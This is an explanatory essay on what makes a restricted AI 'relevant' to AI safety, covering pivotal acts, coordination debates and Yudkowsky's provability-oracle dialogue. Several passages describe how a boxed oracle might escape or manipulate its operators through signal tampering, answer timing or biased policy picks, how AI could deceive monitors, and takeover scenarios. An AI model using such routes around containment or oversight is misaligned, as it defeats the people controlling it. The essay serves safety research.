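# What makes a limited AI relevant to the larger problem of AI safety

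## What does it mean to call a limited AI relevant?

AI safety studies how to build and use AI systems without causing great harm. Many proposals in the field restrict what a system can reason about, output or do, rather than making a very capable system pursue the right goals. For example, a system might only answer questions or only prove theorems. A limited AI here means one whose restrictions make it safer than an unrestricted AI of similar strength.

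Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and one of the founders of AI safety, called a limited AI "relevant" if, when it works exactly as intended, it helps reduce the danger from AI in general. He developed the idea in the mid-2010s in a group of short entries on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped create. The central entry, *Relevant limited AI*, describes the open problem of finding an AI that is restricted enough to be much safer but can still do something that prevents catastrophe.

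### The larger problem

Yudkowsky treated AI as part of what he called the "value achievement dilemma", the question of how life that began on Earth can achieve most of its potential value. In Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, he argued that civilization will eventually settle into one of two stable states, extinction or superintelligence. Extinction is stable because new intelligent life seems unlikely to arise afterwards. Superintelligence is stable because a sufficiently advanced mind will probably keep its goals, since changing them would be a loss by the standard of those goals. A misaligned AI, one that does not pursue what its developers or users intend, could therefore make the wrong goals permanent.

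He listed several ways to fail. A careless developer might create a misaligned AI that rapidly improves itself, engineered viruses might destroy civilization, or rival powers might fight a war with molecular-scale technology. The debate about limited AI mostly concerns the first. The larger problem is to avoid catastrophe during the development of AI more capable than people, even though many parties can build it. One misaligned system may be enough to cause disaster, and a safe system in one laboratory does not stop an unsafe one in another.

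Suppose ten developers each build a very powerful AI, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of it with fatal results. The chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If one developer adopts a perfectly safe design and the other nine change nothing, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. To reduce the risk substantially, the safe system would have to change what happens at the other nine developers or protect everyone from their failures. Real developers copy one another's methods, so their failures would not be independent, but a safety measure used by only one of them would still do little to reduce the overall risk.

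The calculation also depends on the assumption that a single failure is fatal. That assumption is most plausible if an AI can improve itself very quickly, as Yudkowsky feared. If progress is slower, other people and other AIs might contain a dangerous system before it does irreversible harm.

Solving alignment might still leave part of the AI safety problem unsolved. In the forum essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considered what would happen if AIs that faithfully obey their owners spread to many owners. He expected a standoff in which whoever attacks first probably wins, since an attacker could hide while its AI improved its own intelligence and weapons. This depends on attack being easier than defence, which is open to dispute. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued more generally that a civilization that merely avoids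 building superintelligent agents must either prevent them forever or eventually handle them or fail. On this view, limited AI can give people more time, but they still have to decide what to use that time for.

### The definition of relevance

In Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent*, Yudkowsky defined an AI as relevant if it is capable enough to make a major difference to the larger problem. An AI can be irrelevant because it is too weak to do so, or because it is strong but confined to tasks that leave the overall situation unchanged. His example of the second kind is an AI whose operators allow it only to prove or disprove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Even if it were the best mathematician in history, it would be irrelevant unless the answer somehow altered the prospects for AI.

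As a positive example, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that solves the inverse protein folding problem, which is to find a chain of amino acids that will fold into a desired shape. It would use the solution to develop nanotechnology and then shut down other AI projects. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act, meaning an action that settles the larger problem favourably or greatly raises the chance of a favourable outcome. The AI is relevant only if its programmers also have reasonable grounds to think it safe enough to authorize, because otherwise they could not responsibly switch it on.

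The definition is slightly inconsistent on this point. Yudkowsky also wrote on Arbital that an AI is relevant "at all" if its existence can bring about good or bad outcomes, which would make a hostile superintelligence relevant too. The favourable sense is what matters for assessing safety proposals. In that sense, a limited AI is relevant if, working as intended, it can change the overall situation for the better. Yudkowsky was not attached to the word "relevant" and remarked that a better one might help. He also gave "a big neural net" as an example of something irrelevant, but the most capable AI systems are now big neural networks. Relevance therefore has to depend on what a system can do and what its operators allow, however it is built.

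To be relevant, a limited AI must also be part of a larger plan that reaches safety without any step at which "a miracle occurs". A developer cannot just build a restricted system and trust that somebody else will later find a decisive use for it. This puts the burden of proof on the proposer, which is demanding when the uses of research are hard to foresee. The rule still seems reasonable for someone who proposes relying on one kind of AI instead of solving alignment, but it does not apply to someone who only wants to build a useful tool.

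It is less clear how large the change must be. *Value achievement dilemma* calls for a clear path to victory, whereas *Relevant limited AI* asks for "great progress" on the larger problem. An AI that doubled the speed of safety research might count as great progress without providing a clear path to victory. Part of the later disagreement over relevance comes from people applying different standards.

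Three neighbouring words need separating from "relevant":

- A *useful* AI does something people value, such as finding a new medicine. It can do this without affecting who builds dangerous AI or how.
- A *narrow* AI works only in a relatively limited domain, such as chess or driving. The LessWrong forum's entry *Narrow AI* treats narrowness as a matter of degree and gives large language models a fairly large degree of generality, because the domain of text is so wide. Narrowness describes a system's range, and relevance its consequences. The protein-designing AI in Yudkowsky's example might be fairly narrow in its expertise and still relevant.
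- A *transformative* AI, in the sense that Holden Karnofsky, then head of a grant-making foundation, gave the term in 2016, brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI could do that to the economy and leave the larger problem unsolved, or make it worse by giving more parties the means to build dangerous systems.

### Two conditions for an alternative to alignment

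On Arbital, Yudkowsky allowed that there might be ways out other than aligned AI, such as enhancing people's intelligence so that they could solve alignment themselves. But he said any alternative must be both easier or safer than the easiest pivotal form of the alignment problem and a game-changer, meaning that success opens a clear path to victory.

To meet the first condition, a limited AI must be easier to build safely than the easiest aligned AI that could still perform a pivotal act, perhaps one that carries out a single well-defined order. It isn't enough to be easier to build safely than a superintelligence that understands and promotes all human values. If the limited AI needs nearly the same safeguards as the easiest AI that could perform a pivotal act, limiting it has gained little.

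The second condition rules out the common reply that humanity should simply agree to build only the safe kind of AI. Yudkowsky's example was a provability oracle, an imagined AI whose only effect on the world is one checked bit indicating whether a given theorem has a proof. Such an oracle may well be safe, but he objected in *Relevant limited AI* that humanity cannot coordinate indefinitely on developing only one kind of AI, and that the oracle has no obvious use that would stop people from building other kinds.

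Others think coordination is less hopeless. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued that humanity should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence and build something else instead. Such a policy could change the situation if it succeeded, but the change would come mainly from the agreement. The permitted AI would be relevant only if it helped to bring about or maintain that agreement. A commenter on Yudkowsky's entry wanted a higher bar for the AI itself, arguing that people will deploy cheaper unsafe systems if they can.

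### What a restriction can restrict

A designer can limit an AI's *outputs*. An oracle, for example, only answers questions. A chemist might ask which of ten molecules will block an enzyme and receive a number from one to ten. The provability oracle is an extreme version that answers with a single bit. This restriction doesn't limit what the system computes to reach its answer.

A limit on *subject matter* restricts what an AI may think about. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky described "behaviorism", under which an AI may not model other minds beyond an approved level of detail. Such an AI could be an excellent engineer and yet lack the understanding it would need to manipulate its operators. But the same ignorance can make it useless. In an early draft on the larger problem, Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI might build nanotechnology and still be unable to find the rival AI projects it was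 supposed to stop, because finding them requires modelling the people who run them.

Designers could also limit *self-modification*. They would build the AI by running known algorithms on a great deal of computing power, and the AI would not rewrite or improve those algorithms. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* treats this as an exception to the expected course of events. Yudkowsky argued that the practical routes to a very capable AI already involve strong, general optimization, and that such an AI would be expected to optimize itself further.

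Finally, a designer can limit the *scope of the task*. A task AI carries out orders that it can complete with a bounded amount of effort, and then stops. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of an order to paint every car on Earth pink. This is a large job, but it can be finished, whereas an AI ordered to make the world as pink as possible could always do more with more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a task AI a "genie" and contrasts it with a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own to pursue long-term goals. An AI with a standing mandate to promote human welfare, free to choose its own projects, would be a sovereign.

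Karnofsky added a further type, the tool AI, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's organization. A tool AI works out and displays options but does not carry them out. Google Maps, for example, shows the fastest route, and the driver decides whether to take it. A tool is similar to an oracle, and the main difference is that people picture an oracle as an adviser to question and a tool as software to operate.

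These types do not correspond exactly to the kinds of restriction. An oracle may reason about everything, including human psychology, and a task AI may or may not rewrite its own code. Restricting an AI also does not restrict its owners. The owners of a powerful task AI can give it bad orders for as long as they have it, whereas the owners of a sovereign would be tempted to misuse it mainly before its release.

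The restrictions are also hard to impose. As Yudkowsky noted in *Limited AGI*, a general AI has no separate hand-built modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers cannot set different levels of ability for the two. More resources and intelligence also help with almost any goal, so pressure to outgrow a limit could arise in many parts of the system at once. He therefore wanted a limited AI that never searches for ways around its limits, rather than one that runs this dangerous search and relies on a barrier to catch the results.

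### Why safety and relevance pull apart

The restrictions would be less controversial if they didn't make an AI less useful. In *Relevant powerful agent*, Yudkowsky complained that many proposals restrict an AI's uses so severely that nothing it may still do seems able to solve the larger problem. Proposals for more consequential uses run into the usual problems of making a very capable AI safe.

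The trouble is worst when the AI must operate in the real world. This is a rich domain, meaning that it has too many possible strategies for people to search and no known rules that exclude the dangerous ones. For example, an AI ordered to shut down other AI projects would have to find them, choose among a vast number of ways to stop them, and cope with people who resist. Its overseers could not list its options beforehand, so they would have to trust its judgement about which methods are acceptable. Yudkowsky thought that such a task tends to require full trust, in which case limiting the AI loses much of its purpose.

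The forum post *Bounded AI might be viable* is more hopeful about the same trade-off. It describes two thresholds, one at which combinations of capabilities become catastrophically dangerous, and another at which they deliver a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence. Between them may lie a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are strong enough to deliver those benefits but too weak to cause that kind of disaster. The zone exists only if the benefits threshold comes first. Even then, delivering those benefits wouldn't necessarily make an AI relevant, since a civilization could have abundant energy and medicine while someone elsewhere was building an unrestricted AI.

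### Three open routes

In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky asked for a task that would make great progress on the larger problem of AI safety if an AI carried it out correctly. He also described three features that might make the AI for that task unusually safe.

1. *The goal is exceptionally easy to specify.* Designers often give an AI a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. A loose rule invites perverse solutions: told to produce world peace, an AI might kill everyone. A task with a precisely describable end state would avoid some of these failures. It would not govern the means, though, and an AI could reach exactly the right end state and wreck a great deal on the way. Yudkowsky therefore made this route conditional on a trustworthy method for building low-impact AI, which avoids large side effects.

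2. *A known algorithm is enough.* If an AI can do the task without improving itself, its designers need not prove that its goals will survive each round of rewriting. Here too he attached a condition, that someone has a trustworthy way to build such an agent. Stable code does not by itself guarantee good goals or predictable plans.

3. *The options are few or orderly enough to understand.* The designers would constrain the AI so drastically that its domain is no longer rich, and people know every class of action open to it. The domain must still contain a trustworthy solution that people could not have found unaided. This is not a contradiction. The rules of a proof system can be completely clear while a particular proof lies far beyond any human mathematician. The hard part is to find a problem with this structure whose solution also changes the situation with AI.

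All three start from a task that nobody had yet supplied. Yudkowsky set aside another part of the entry for what goes wrong when someone eagerly announces, "We just need AI that does X!", and left a note to fill it in later.

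## Why is being useful not enough?

An AI could do many useful things, such as advancing mathematics, making the world's software more secure, or helping governments prepare for disasters. Yudkowsky agreed that such systems would be worth having, but he asked whether they would lead to a pivotal act. He deliberately set that threshold so high that most useful things do not reach it.

### What counts as a pivotal act

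In Yudkowsky's fullest definition, a pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now, and an existential catastrophe is an event that will make a large negative one. At first he used "pivotal" for both. Researchers then found that they had no precise word for the positive actions, so by late 2021 they reserved the term for them.

The bar for an existential catastrophe is just as high. An AI that turned everything within its reach into paperclips would meet it. Yudkowsky did not count robotic cars malfunctioning in many places at once and running over pedestrians, because humanity would carry on, even though the event might influence how people develop AI afterwards.

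Yudkowsky called the definition "guarded", meaning that people should not stretch it to nearby cases. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant could study how an AI that rewrites itself might keep its goals, but might get nowhere. A paper on how self-driving lorries will affect employment is much easier to finish. To justify it, the applicant can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are harder to keep out of an AI arms race. No step is absurd, but a paper can have some effect on the outcome without changing it decisively. If people stretched the definition this way, Yudkowsky expected the money to go to research that universities would have done anyway.

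Delaying dangerous AI by a few years is a pivotal act only if there is a way to use the time, though some people mistakenly apply the term to any such delay. A six-year delay would be enough if somebody had a plan that would bring lasting safety if humanity survived six more years. Without such a plan, humanity would face the same danger six years later.

One reader objected that a writer cannot simply declare it discourteous to use a term loosely. Another thought a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", would need less protection from loose use.

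Work can also be valuable without meeting the threshold. Yudkowsky wrote that raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. If the bad outcome is everyone's death, that percentage point is worth about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive today. He also conceded that nobody would need the concept if they could reliably quantify each project's contribution. The concept is a rule of thumb for a field where such numbers are rarely available and researchers are tempted to choose work they know they can finish.

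### Adding to a large pool

According to Yudkowsky, weak arguments that something is pivotal often claim that it adds to a large pool of good things, such as economic growth or friendliness between nations, and that this pool affects the outcome with AI. Since many other things add to the same pool, one more changes it very little.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the effect shrinks. Suppose that helping lorry drivers find new jobs speeds up world economic growth by 1 per cent, that hostility between countries changes by one-tenth as much as growth, and that the risk of an arms race changes by one-tenth as much as hostility. The risk then changes by 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one part in ten thousand. Even a perfect theorem prover has this problem, because it contributes only to mathematics, one of many things that AI safety research needs.

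Yudkowsky contrasted this with an AI that makes copies of human researchers. Under behaviorism, the AI is not allowed to model human minds in any detail, but it can build molecular nanotechnology. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and it does so without simulating whole brains as tests. The operators then upload 50 researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.

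In one ordinary month, each of the 50 uploads would live through 10,000 months, or about 833 years, for a total of some 41,700 researcher-years. It would take 500,000 ordinary researchers to do as much work in the same month, but each of them would have only that month to think. The uploads could spend a century on one approach, find that it fails, and start again.

The uploaded researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail, but success would depend less on speed. Without the uploads, the same 50 people would have to hurry because they would be racing the rest of the world. The uploads would give even a developer only a month ahead of its rivals time to check everything. The AI also provides something that would otherwise not exist, whereas the theorem prover only adds to the mathematics that people already produce.

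The example leaves out some difficulties. If the researchers needed to train a new AI and training took a month of ordinary time, they would wait 833 years for the result. They could use the extra time only for work that is mostly thinking, or for experiments that run as fast as they do. They would also have to stay sane and cooperative for centuries.

The uploads at least show that a pivotal act need not involve attacking anyone. In his 2023 essay *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, Johannes Mayer complains that many people take the term to mean using AI to take over the world. His example, "Omniscient ML Researchers", involves no single controlling structure.

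### A deck of cards

Yudkowsky also compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are fatal ones, and the other cards are lesser AI systems. Dealing continues until an ace appears.

Suppose a shuffled deck contains r red aces and b black ones. Each ace is equally likely to come first, so the chance that the first is red is r/(r + b). The number of other cards and the speed of dealing don't affect this chance. With one red ace and nine black ones, the first ace appears on average at about the ninth card in a deck of 100 and at about the ninety-first in a deck of 1,000, but the chance that it is red is 10 per cent in both cases.

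In this model, a card that changes the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red is pivotal, even though the game continues. Yudkowsky compared the uploads to such a card. A card that slows the dealing by 1 per cent, or adds or removes an ordinary card, is not pivotal. He used this distinction to answer people who say companies will build voice assistants instead of general AI because consumers want them. In the model, a voice assistant is an ordinary card, and adding it doesn't remove the aces from the deck.

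In reality, the deck can change while people are dealing. If safety research improves every year, a superintelligence that arrives later is more likely to be a good one. Suppose, for illustration, that the red share starts at 10 per cent and rises by 2 percentage points a year. An ace arrives at a constant rate of 20 per cent a year, so the average wait is 1/0.2, or five years. The expected chance that it is red is then 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 per cent. More generally, the chance is p + g/λ, where p is the initial red share, g is the yearly gain and λ is the yearly arrival rate of aces.

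| Change to the illustration | Average wait | Chance of a red ace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 20% |
| Deal 1% more slowly | 5.05 years | 20.1% |
| Halve the rate | 10 years | about 30% |
| Keep the rate, double the yearly gain | 5 years | 30% |

Slowing the deal by 1 per cent adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance, which is far from pivotal. But small changes can add up. If 69 separate measures each slowed the deal by 1 per cent, they would together halve the rate, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5, and raise the chance from 20 to about 30 per cent.

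Whether slowing down helps depends entirely on g, the yearly gain. If g is zero, the chance stays at 10 per cent and slowing down achieves nothing, as in Yudkowsky's original deck. If g is negative, perhaps because more reckless developers join each year, slowing down makes things worse.

### "No pivotal weak acts"

The AI that uploads researchers is very powerful, and its operators would be in great danger if its goals were wrong. A weaker AI would be more reassuring, but Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that no such AI can be enough. The essay explains why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless something changes.

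The fifth point of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" answers people who ask why we don't use AI only for some task that seems safe. Yudkowsky writes that sometimes the task requires an AI that is not passively safe, where "passively safe" means too weak to do great harm whatever it aims at. More often, he says, the task would not stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. He gives the example of a sponge, which is very passively safe but would not stop that developer either.

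The sixth point is that the first developers of very powerful AI must use it for some large task that prevents others from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky expected that within two years of the first actor gaining the ability to destroy the world, about five more would have it, which leaves little time. His example of a sufficient task is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He did not recommend this, because tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over the world, which would make the task needlessly hard to align. He meant it as a mild overestimate of the power required, and said that every real candidate he knew of was too far from acceptable public policy to name. His estimate is therefore hard to check, because readers have to judge how much power is necessary from an example he does not endorse.

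The seventh point is that there are no pivotal weak acts. Yudkowsky's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A pivotal act must prevent every other developer from building an AI that destroys the world.
2. People cannot do this now. If they could, they would not need to wait for AI.
3. They therefore need an AI that can do things they could not work out for themselves, against opponents about as capable as they are.
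4. An AI that can do such things is not safe because of its weakness.

He added that a developer cannot get around this with practice. Some AI systems learn a task from millions of attempts in a safe environment, but nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because other people would notice. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept an imperfectly aligned AI if it carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

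The conclusion is plausible, but the argument does not prove it. Part of the evidence is that people have looked for a pivotal weak act and not found one. The third step also assumes that people cannot solve the problem because they lack the necessary ideas, when they might instead lack labour or agreement. For example, programmers know how to correct many kinds of security flaws but never have time to correct them all. A million copies of an AI no better than a competent programmer might correct them all without any idea beyond human reach. It is less clear that these copies would be passively safe, since a million competent programmers could also do a great deal of harm.

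The seventh point rules out only weakness as a way to make a pivotal AI safe. A limited AI might be very strong and safe for another reason, such as having an exceptionally clear goal or working in a domain whose options people fully understand. Those possibilities need to be argued separately.

### One act or many

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act. But in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argued that if it is so dangerous for one person, company or AI to change the course of history alone, nobody should plan to. Humanity could still aim for the same result, which he called a pivotal outcome, through a process that involves many institutions.

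Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of devices can send out an electromagnetic pulse to disable equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. Critch did not claim that this system would be enough, and he admitted that the coordination would be very difficult.

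Critch was especially worried about what happens before anyone acts. A laboratory that plans to destroy everyone else's chips frightens its rivals, who then take more risks to get ahead of it. It also has to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and national borders, and the head of the laboratory might reasonably fear that they will one day do the same to him. Critch thought that a company developing AI could usually show its early systems to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger instead, and that those outsiders could help regulate AI. He even supported building devices that could shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, as long as the AI developers did not control them.

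Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded gentler only because Critch had described it vaguely. Somebody would have to monitor the world's computers, control the pulse devices, and deal with countries that refused to take part. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such measures are frightening.

In the discussion below Critch's essay, one commenter pointed out a technical difficulty that would remain however many institutions took part. Imprecise detectors would shut down nearly every computer if they reacted quickly, and could miss a rogue AI if they reacted slowly. If the detectors were precise but never updated, their designers would have had to solve a very hard problem once and for all. If they were updated, a rogue AI could attack the people and software that supplied the updates. Another commenter, who had worked on secure systems, suggested having people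 review every alarm, but agreed that the detectors might miss a rogue AI even if nobody hacked them.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, was happy to add pivotal processes to the list of options but did not want to exclude pivotal acts. Every additional institution adds another way for a plan to fail and makes the plan harder to analyse. He also distinguished a project that does no harm from one that leaves the world safer. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AI project could slow itself down until a careless one overtook it.

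Part of this dispute is about words, since one can always describe a series of actions as a single plan. The rest is about who decides and how many people have to agree. Another of Critch's readers described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while unlimited political power would remove the need for special technology. Realistic plans need some of both, and more of one when they have less of the other. On this view, how capable a limited AI must be to be relevant depends partly on how willing people are to cooperate.

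### Whether the threshold is real

Other critics thought the concept of a pivotal act creates a sharp boundary where none exists. One objected, in a comment on Critch's essay, that the concept makes people ignore gradual processes, such as one that each year leads 20 per cent of AI developers to take safety seriously.

If such a process persuaded a fifth of the remaining careless developers each year, it would persuade about 67 per cent within five years, or roughly seven of the ten in the earlier calculation. If those seven became perfectly safe and the other three remained as risky as before, the total risk would fall from about 40 per cent to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. That would be a drastic improvement by most standards, though no single year's progress would look like a pivotal act.

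The same side of the debate often compares AI to a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe with many layers of protection that stop failures from spreading. A police squad could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room in time, but nobody would base nuclear safety on that.

Defenders of the threshold reply that this is too general to be much guidance. Most complex systems may become safer through many small improvements, but AI could be an exception, and we can't tell from a rule about complex systems whether it is. They also suspect that many vague plans only sound helpful and that even together they would never end the period of danger. People who use the concept of a pivotal act have to say how that period ends. This is a fair demand to make of a whole strategy, but it is less reasonable to make it of every project within the strategy, as the example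 of the ten developers shows.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, shares many of Yudkowsky's fears but rejected the search for pivotal acts. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that there may be no clear warning that everyone accepts. But he thought aligned AI could reduce the danger in several ordinary ways, none of which has to be decisive. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up "free energy", his term for opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For instance, if aligned systems have already repaired insecure software, a hostile system has fewer computers to take over.

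As a compromise, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests speaking of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI instead of a pivotal act. Such a defence could be one dramatic action or years of routine protection. But the compromise keeps Yudkowsky's requirement that somebody must be able to align an AI capable enough to be used in the defence.

### Modest tools that arrive early

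*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, makes a more detailed case for small contributions. It recommends speeding up AI applications that would help people deal with catastrophic risks. Some, such as tools for forecasting and fact-checking, would help people understand what is happening. Others would help them cooperate, for example by finding acceptable compromises or verifying that countries keep to a treaty. A third group would address specific dangers by improving computer security, detecting new pandemics or automating AI safety research.

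Companies will eventually build most of the valuable tools anyway, so Forethought does not expect anyone to make one arrive decades sooner. The gain might be a few weeks for an obviously profitable tool, and many months or even years for one that companies neglect. People could bring a tool into use sooner by collecting training data for it, creating tests that show developers what to improve, persuading AI companies to give it more computing power, or preparing institutions to use it as soon as it works.

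Speeding up a protective tool by a few months can have a very large effect if the tool then arrives before the danger, because the order in which abilities arrive may matter more than their dates. Suppose AI systems learn to break into a certain kind of computer network in month 20, and a tool to protect those networks is due in month 22. Speeding up the tool by three months would deliver it in month 19, a month before the break-ins become possible. If the tool had been due in month 44, the same speedup would still have left the networks exposed for nearly two years.

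This is a better argument than the one about unemployed lorry drivers, because the tool directly counters a particular danger. But nobody knows in advance when the danger or the protection will arrive. If the gap between them were equally likely to be anything from zero to 24 months, a three-month speed-up would have only a 12.5 per cent chance of closing it. A funder who supports many such tools can accept those odds more easily than a developer relying on one.

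Forethought also mentions an indirect benefit of the kind that Yudkowsky's guard excludes. AI could improve harvests, which might make wars less likely and so reduce the risk of a final catastrophe. But Forethought guesses that more direct applications deserve priority, so it agrees with Yudkowsky about where most of the effort should go.

Yudkowsky and Forethought disagree about tools that improve public reasoning. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky used almost exactly this idea as an example of something too weak. He imagined GPT-4 posting scientifically informed arguments on Twitter, and said this would be "cool" but would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world. Forethought could answer that better reasoning might lead governments to stop the laboratory. It is uncertain whether they would act in time, and some of the tools might make things worse. Forethought itself warns that coordination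 tools could help a small group seize and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats.

One practical advantage of this approach is that a single company or charity can often start work on a useful tool without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires broad agreement. Critch's objection to acting alone hardly applies, since a better forecasting tool threatens no one. Forethought suggested that perhaps 30 per cent of people working to reduce existential risk should already be focusing on such applications.

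### How fast AI will improve

These disagreements depend heavily on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability, a rise researchers call a "takeoff". If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a new tool has little time to spread, governments have little time to react, and the first very powerful AI may face no serious competition. Whatever protects the world must then be extremely powerful or already in place, which favours Yudkowsky's threshold. If the takeoff lasts years, many people will use AI systems that are strong but not yet overwhelming, and small improvements will have time to accumulate.

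Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the normal rate. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano had told him a slow takeoff was now only 40 per cent likely. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that one of the best-known advocates of gradual progress is far from certain of it.

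Yudkowsky denies that a slow takeoff would solve the problem. He argues that raising a dragon slowly does not remove the moment when it becomes strong enough to burn down the city. At that point its owners have to rely on what they learned from a smaller dragon. He imagines that 24 conditions change between AI systems that can fail harmlessly and ones whose failure kills everyone. Researchers notice 12 of the changes in advance and deliberately reproduce six more, but the last six surprise them. If a third of their safety methods then fail, he expects everyone to die.

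Whether they would die depends on how the safety methods work together. Suppose each of three methods has an independent two-thirds chance of still working despite the surprises. If all three must work, the chance of success is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. If any one is enough, perhaps because a single alarm leads the operators to switch the AI off, the chance is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96 per cent. Real safety methods are unlikely to be so independent, since an AI clever enough to deceive one monitor might deceive the others in the same way.

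Another critic asked whether AI systems would start wanting to take over before or after they became able to. If they want to long before they are able to, developers can observe failed attempts and test remedies. If they are far more capable than people long before they want to take over, developers can ask them for help with alignment. The worst case is that both happen at nearly the same time, which very fast progress makes more likely. Slow progress leaves more time between the two, but developers still have to use it. Christiano agreed that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but similarly argued that they can learn something about it from earlier failures.

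The speed of progress also affects when a delay is most useful. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the case that time during a takeoff is more useful than time before it, so it can be sensible to give up some time now for more time later. In terms of the deck of cards, the yearly gain would be small at first and larger once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones. If an early year added half a percentage point and a late year added five, slowing AI down for one year at the critical time would help as much as slowing it down for ten years today.

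*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives a reason to value the earlier years as well. If more time passes before AI begins to improve itself rapidly, governments and companies can adopt existing systems, which might help them make better decisions and agree on policies more easily. More people would also gain access to AI that can produce misinformation or help develop biological weapons, though defences against such weapons might improve too. The essay judges that the benefits of this wider use outweigh the harms.

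## What could people do with a perfectly safe theorem prover?

The provability oracle is Yudkowsky's clearest example of an AI that might be safe but not relevant. He develops it in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an imagined conversation in which Alice proposes one restriction after another and Bob looks for what could still go wrong. The later exchanges are only notes, so readers have to fill in some of the reasoning.

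### Alice's restrictions

Alice starts with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It controls no robots or factories, so it affects the world only when a person acts on an answer. Bob replies that this holds only if the AI has no aim beyond answering, which is hard to state as a precise goal. The restriction also makes the AI less useful, since an AI free to build things might carry out a pivotal act. An oracle could do the same by writing the code for an AI that acts, but then the oracle would be no easier to make safe. Bob adds that if an oracle were only 0.01 per cent safer than a task AI, or 99.9 per cent as hard to build, the lost usefulness would outweigh the gain.

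Alice then isolates the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link that sends its answers to Earth. Bob wonders whether the AI could alter the radio signal by changing the flow of electrons in its own transistors, so Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Physical escape now looks very hard, but the AI can no longer run experiments or deal with a rival project itself. It could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice would tell it nothing about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal about them from its own code.

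Alice next limits each answer to a few bits, where a bit is a choice between two values. Such an answer is too short to contain a persuasive argument or a blueprint with a hidden flaw. The AI might still send a signal by choosing when to answer, so Alice controls the timing too. People lose the explanations and designs that were the main reason to consult such an AI, and Bob asks what interesting thing they could do with the remaining bits.

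Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. People write both policies, which prevents the AI from introducing its own plan but also from offering a better one. But nobody can check the answer, so a misaligned AI could name whichever policy is more likely to lead to a hostile AI. Twenty such answers would select one of about a million (2²⁰) courses of action.

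Alice replies that the AI would gain nothing by this, since it can't make a deal with AIs that don't exist yet. Bob says that it can, and that there is proof. He probably means mathematical results about programs that cooperate because they can predict each other's behaviour from their code. This is the most speculative part of the dialogue, but Bob's worry doesn't depend on it, because an AI whose own goals favour one of the policies already has a reason to recommend that policy.

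### How a machine can check a proof

Alice's last move is to ask only questions whose answers people can check without trusting the AI. For this she needs formal proofs.

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact symbolic language. Each statement is either an axiom, which is a starting assumption, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, one common rule says that from "A" and "if A then B" you may write "B". A very short proof might look like this:

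1. It is raining. (axiom)
2. If it is raining, the street is wet. (axiom)
3. The street is wet. (from 1 and 2)

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line in the list fits a rule. The test requires no facts about rain. If line 3 read "the roof is wet", the checker would reject the proof because the words don't match. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, which gives the oracle its name, is a short collection of axioms about sets from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

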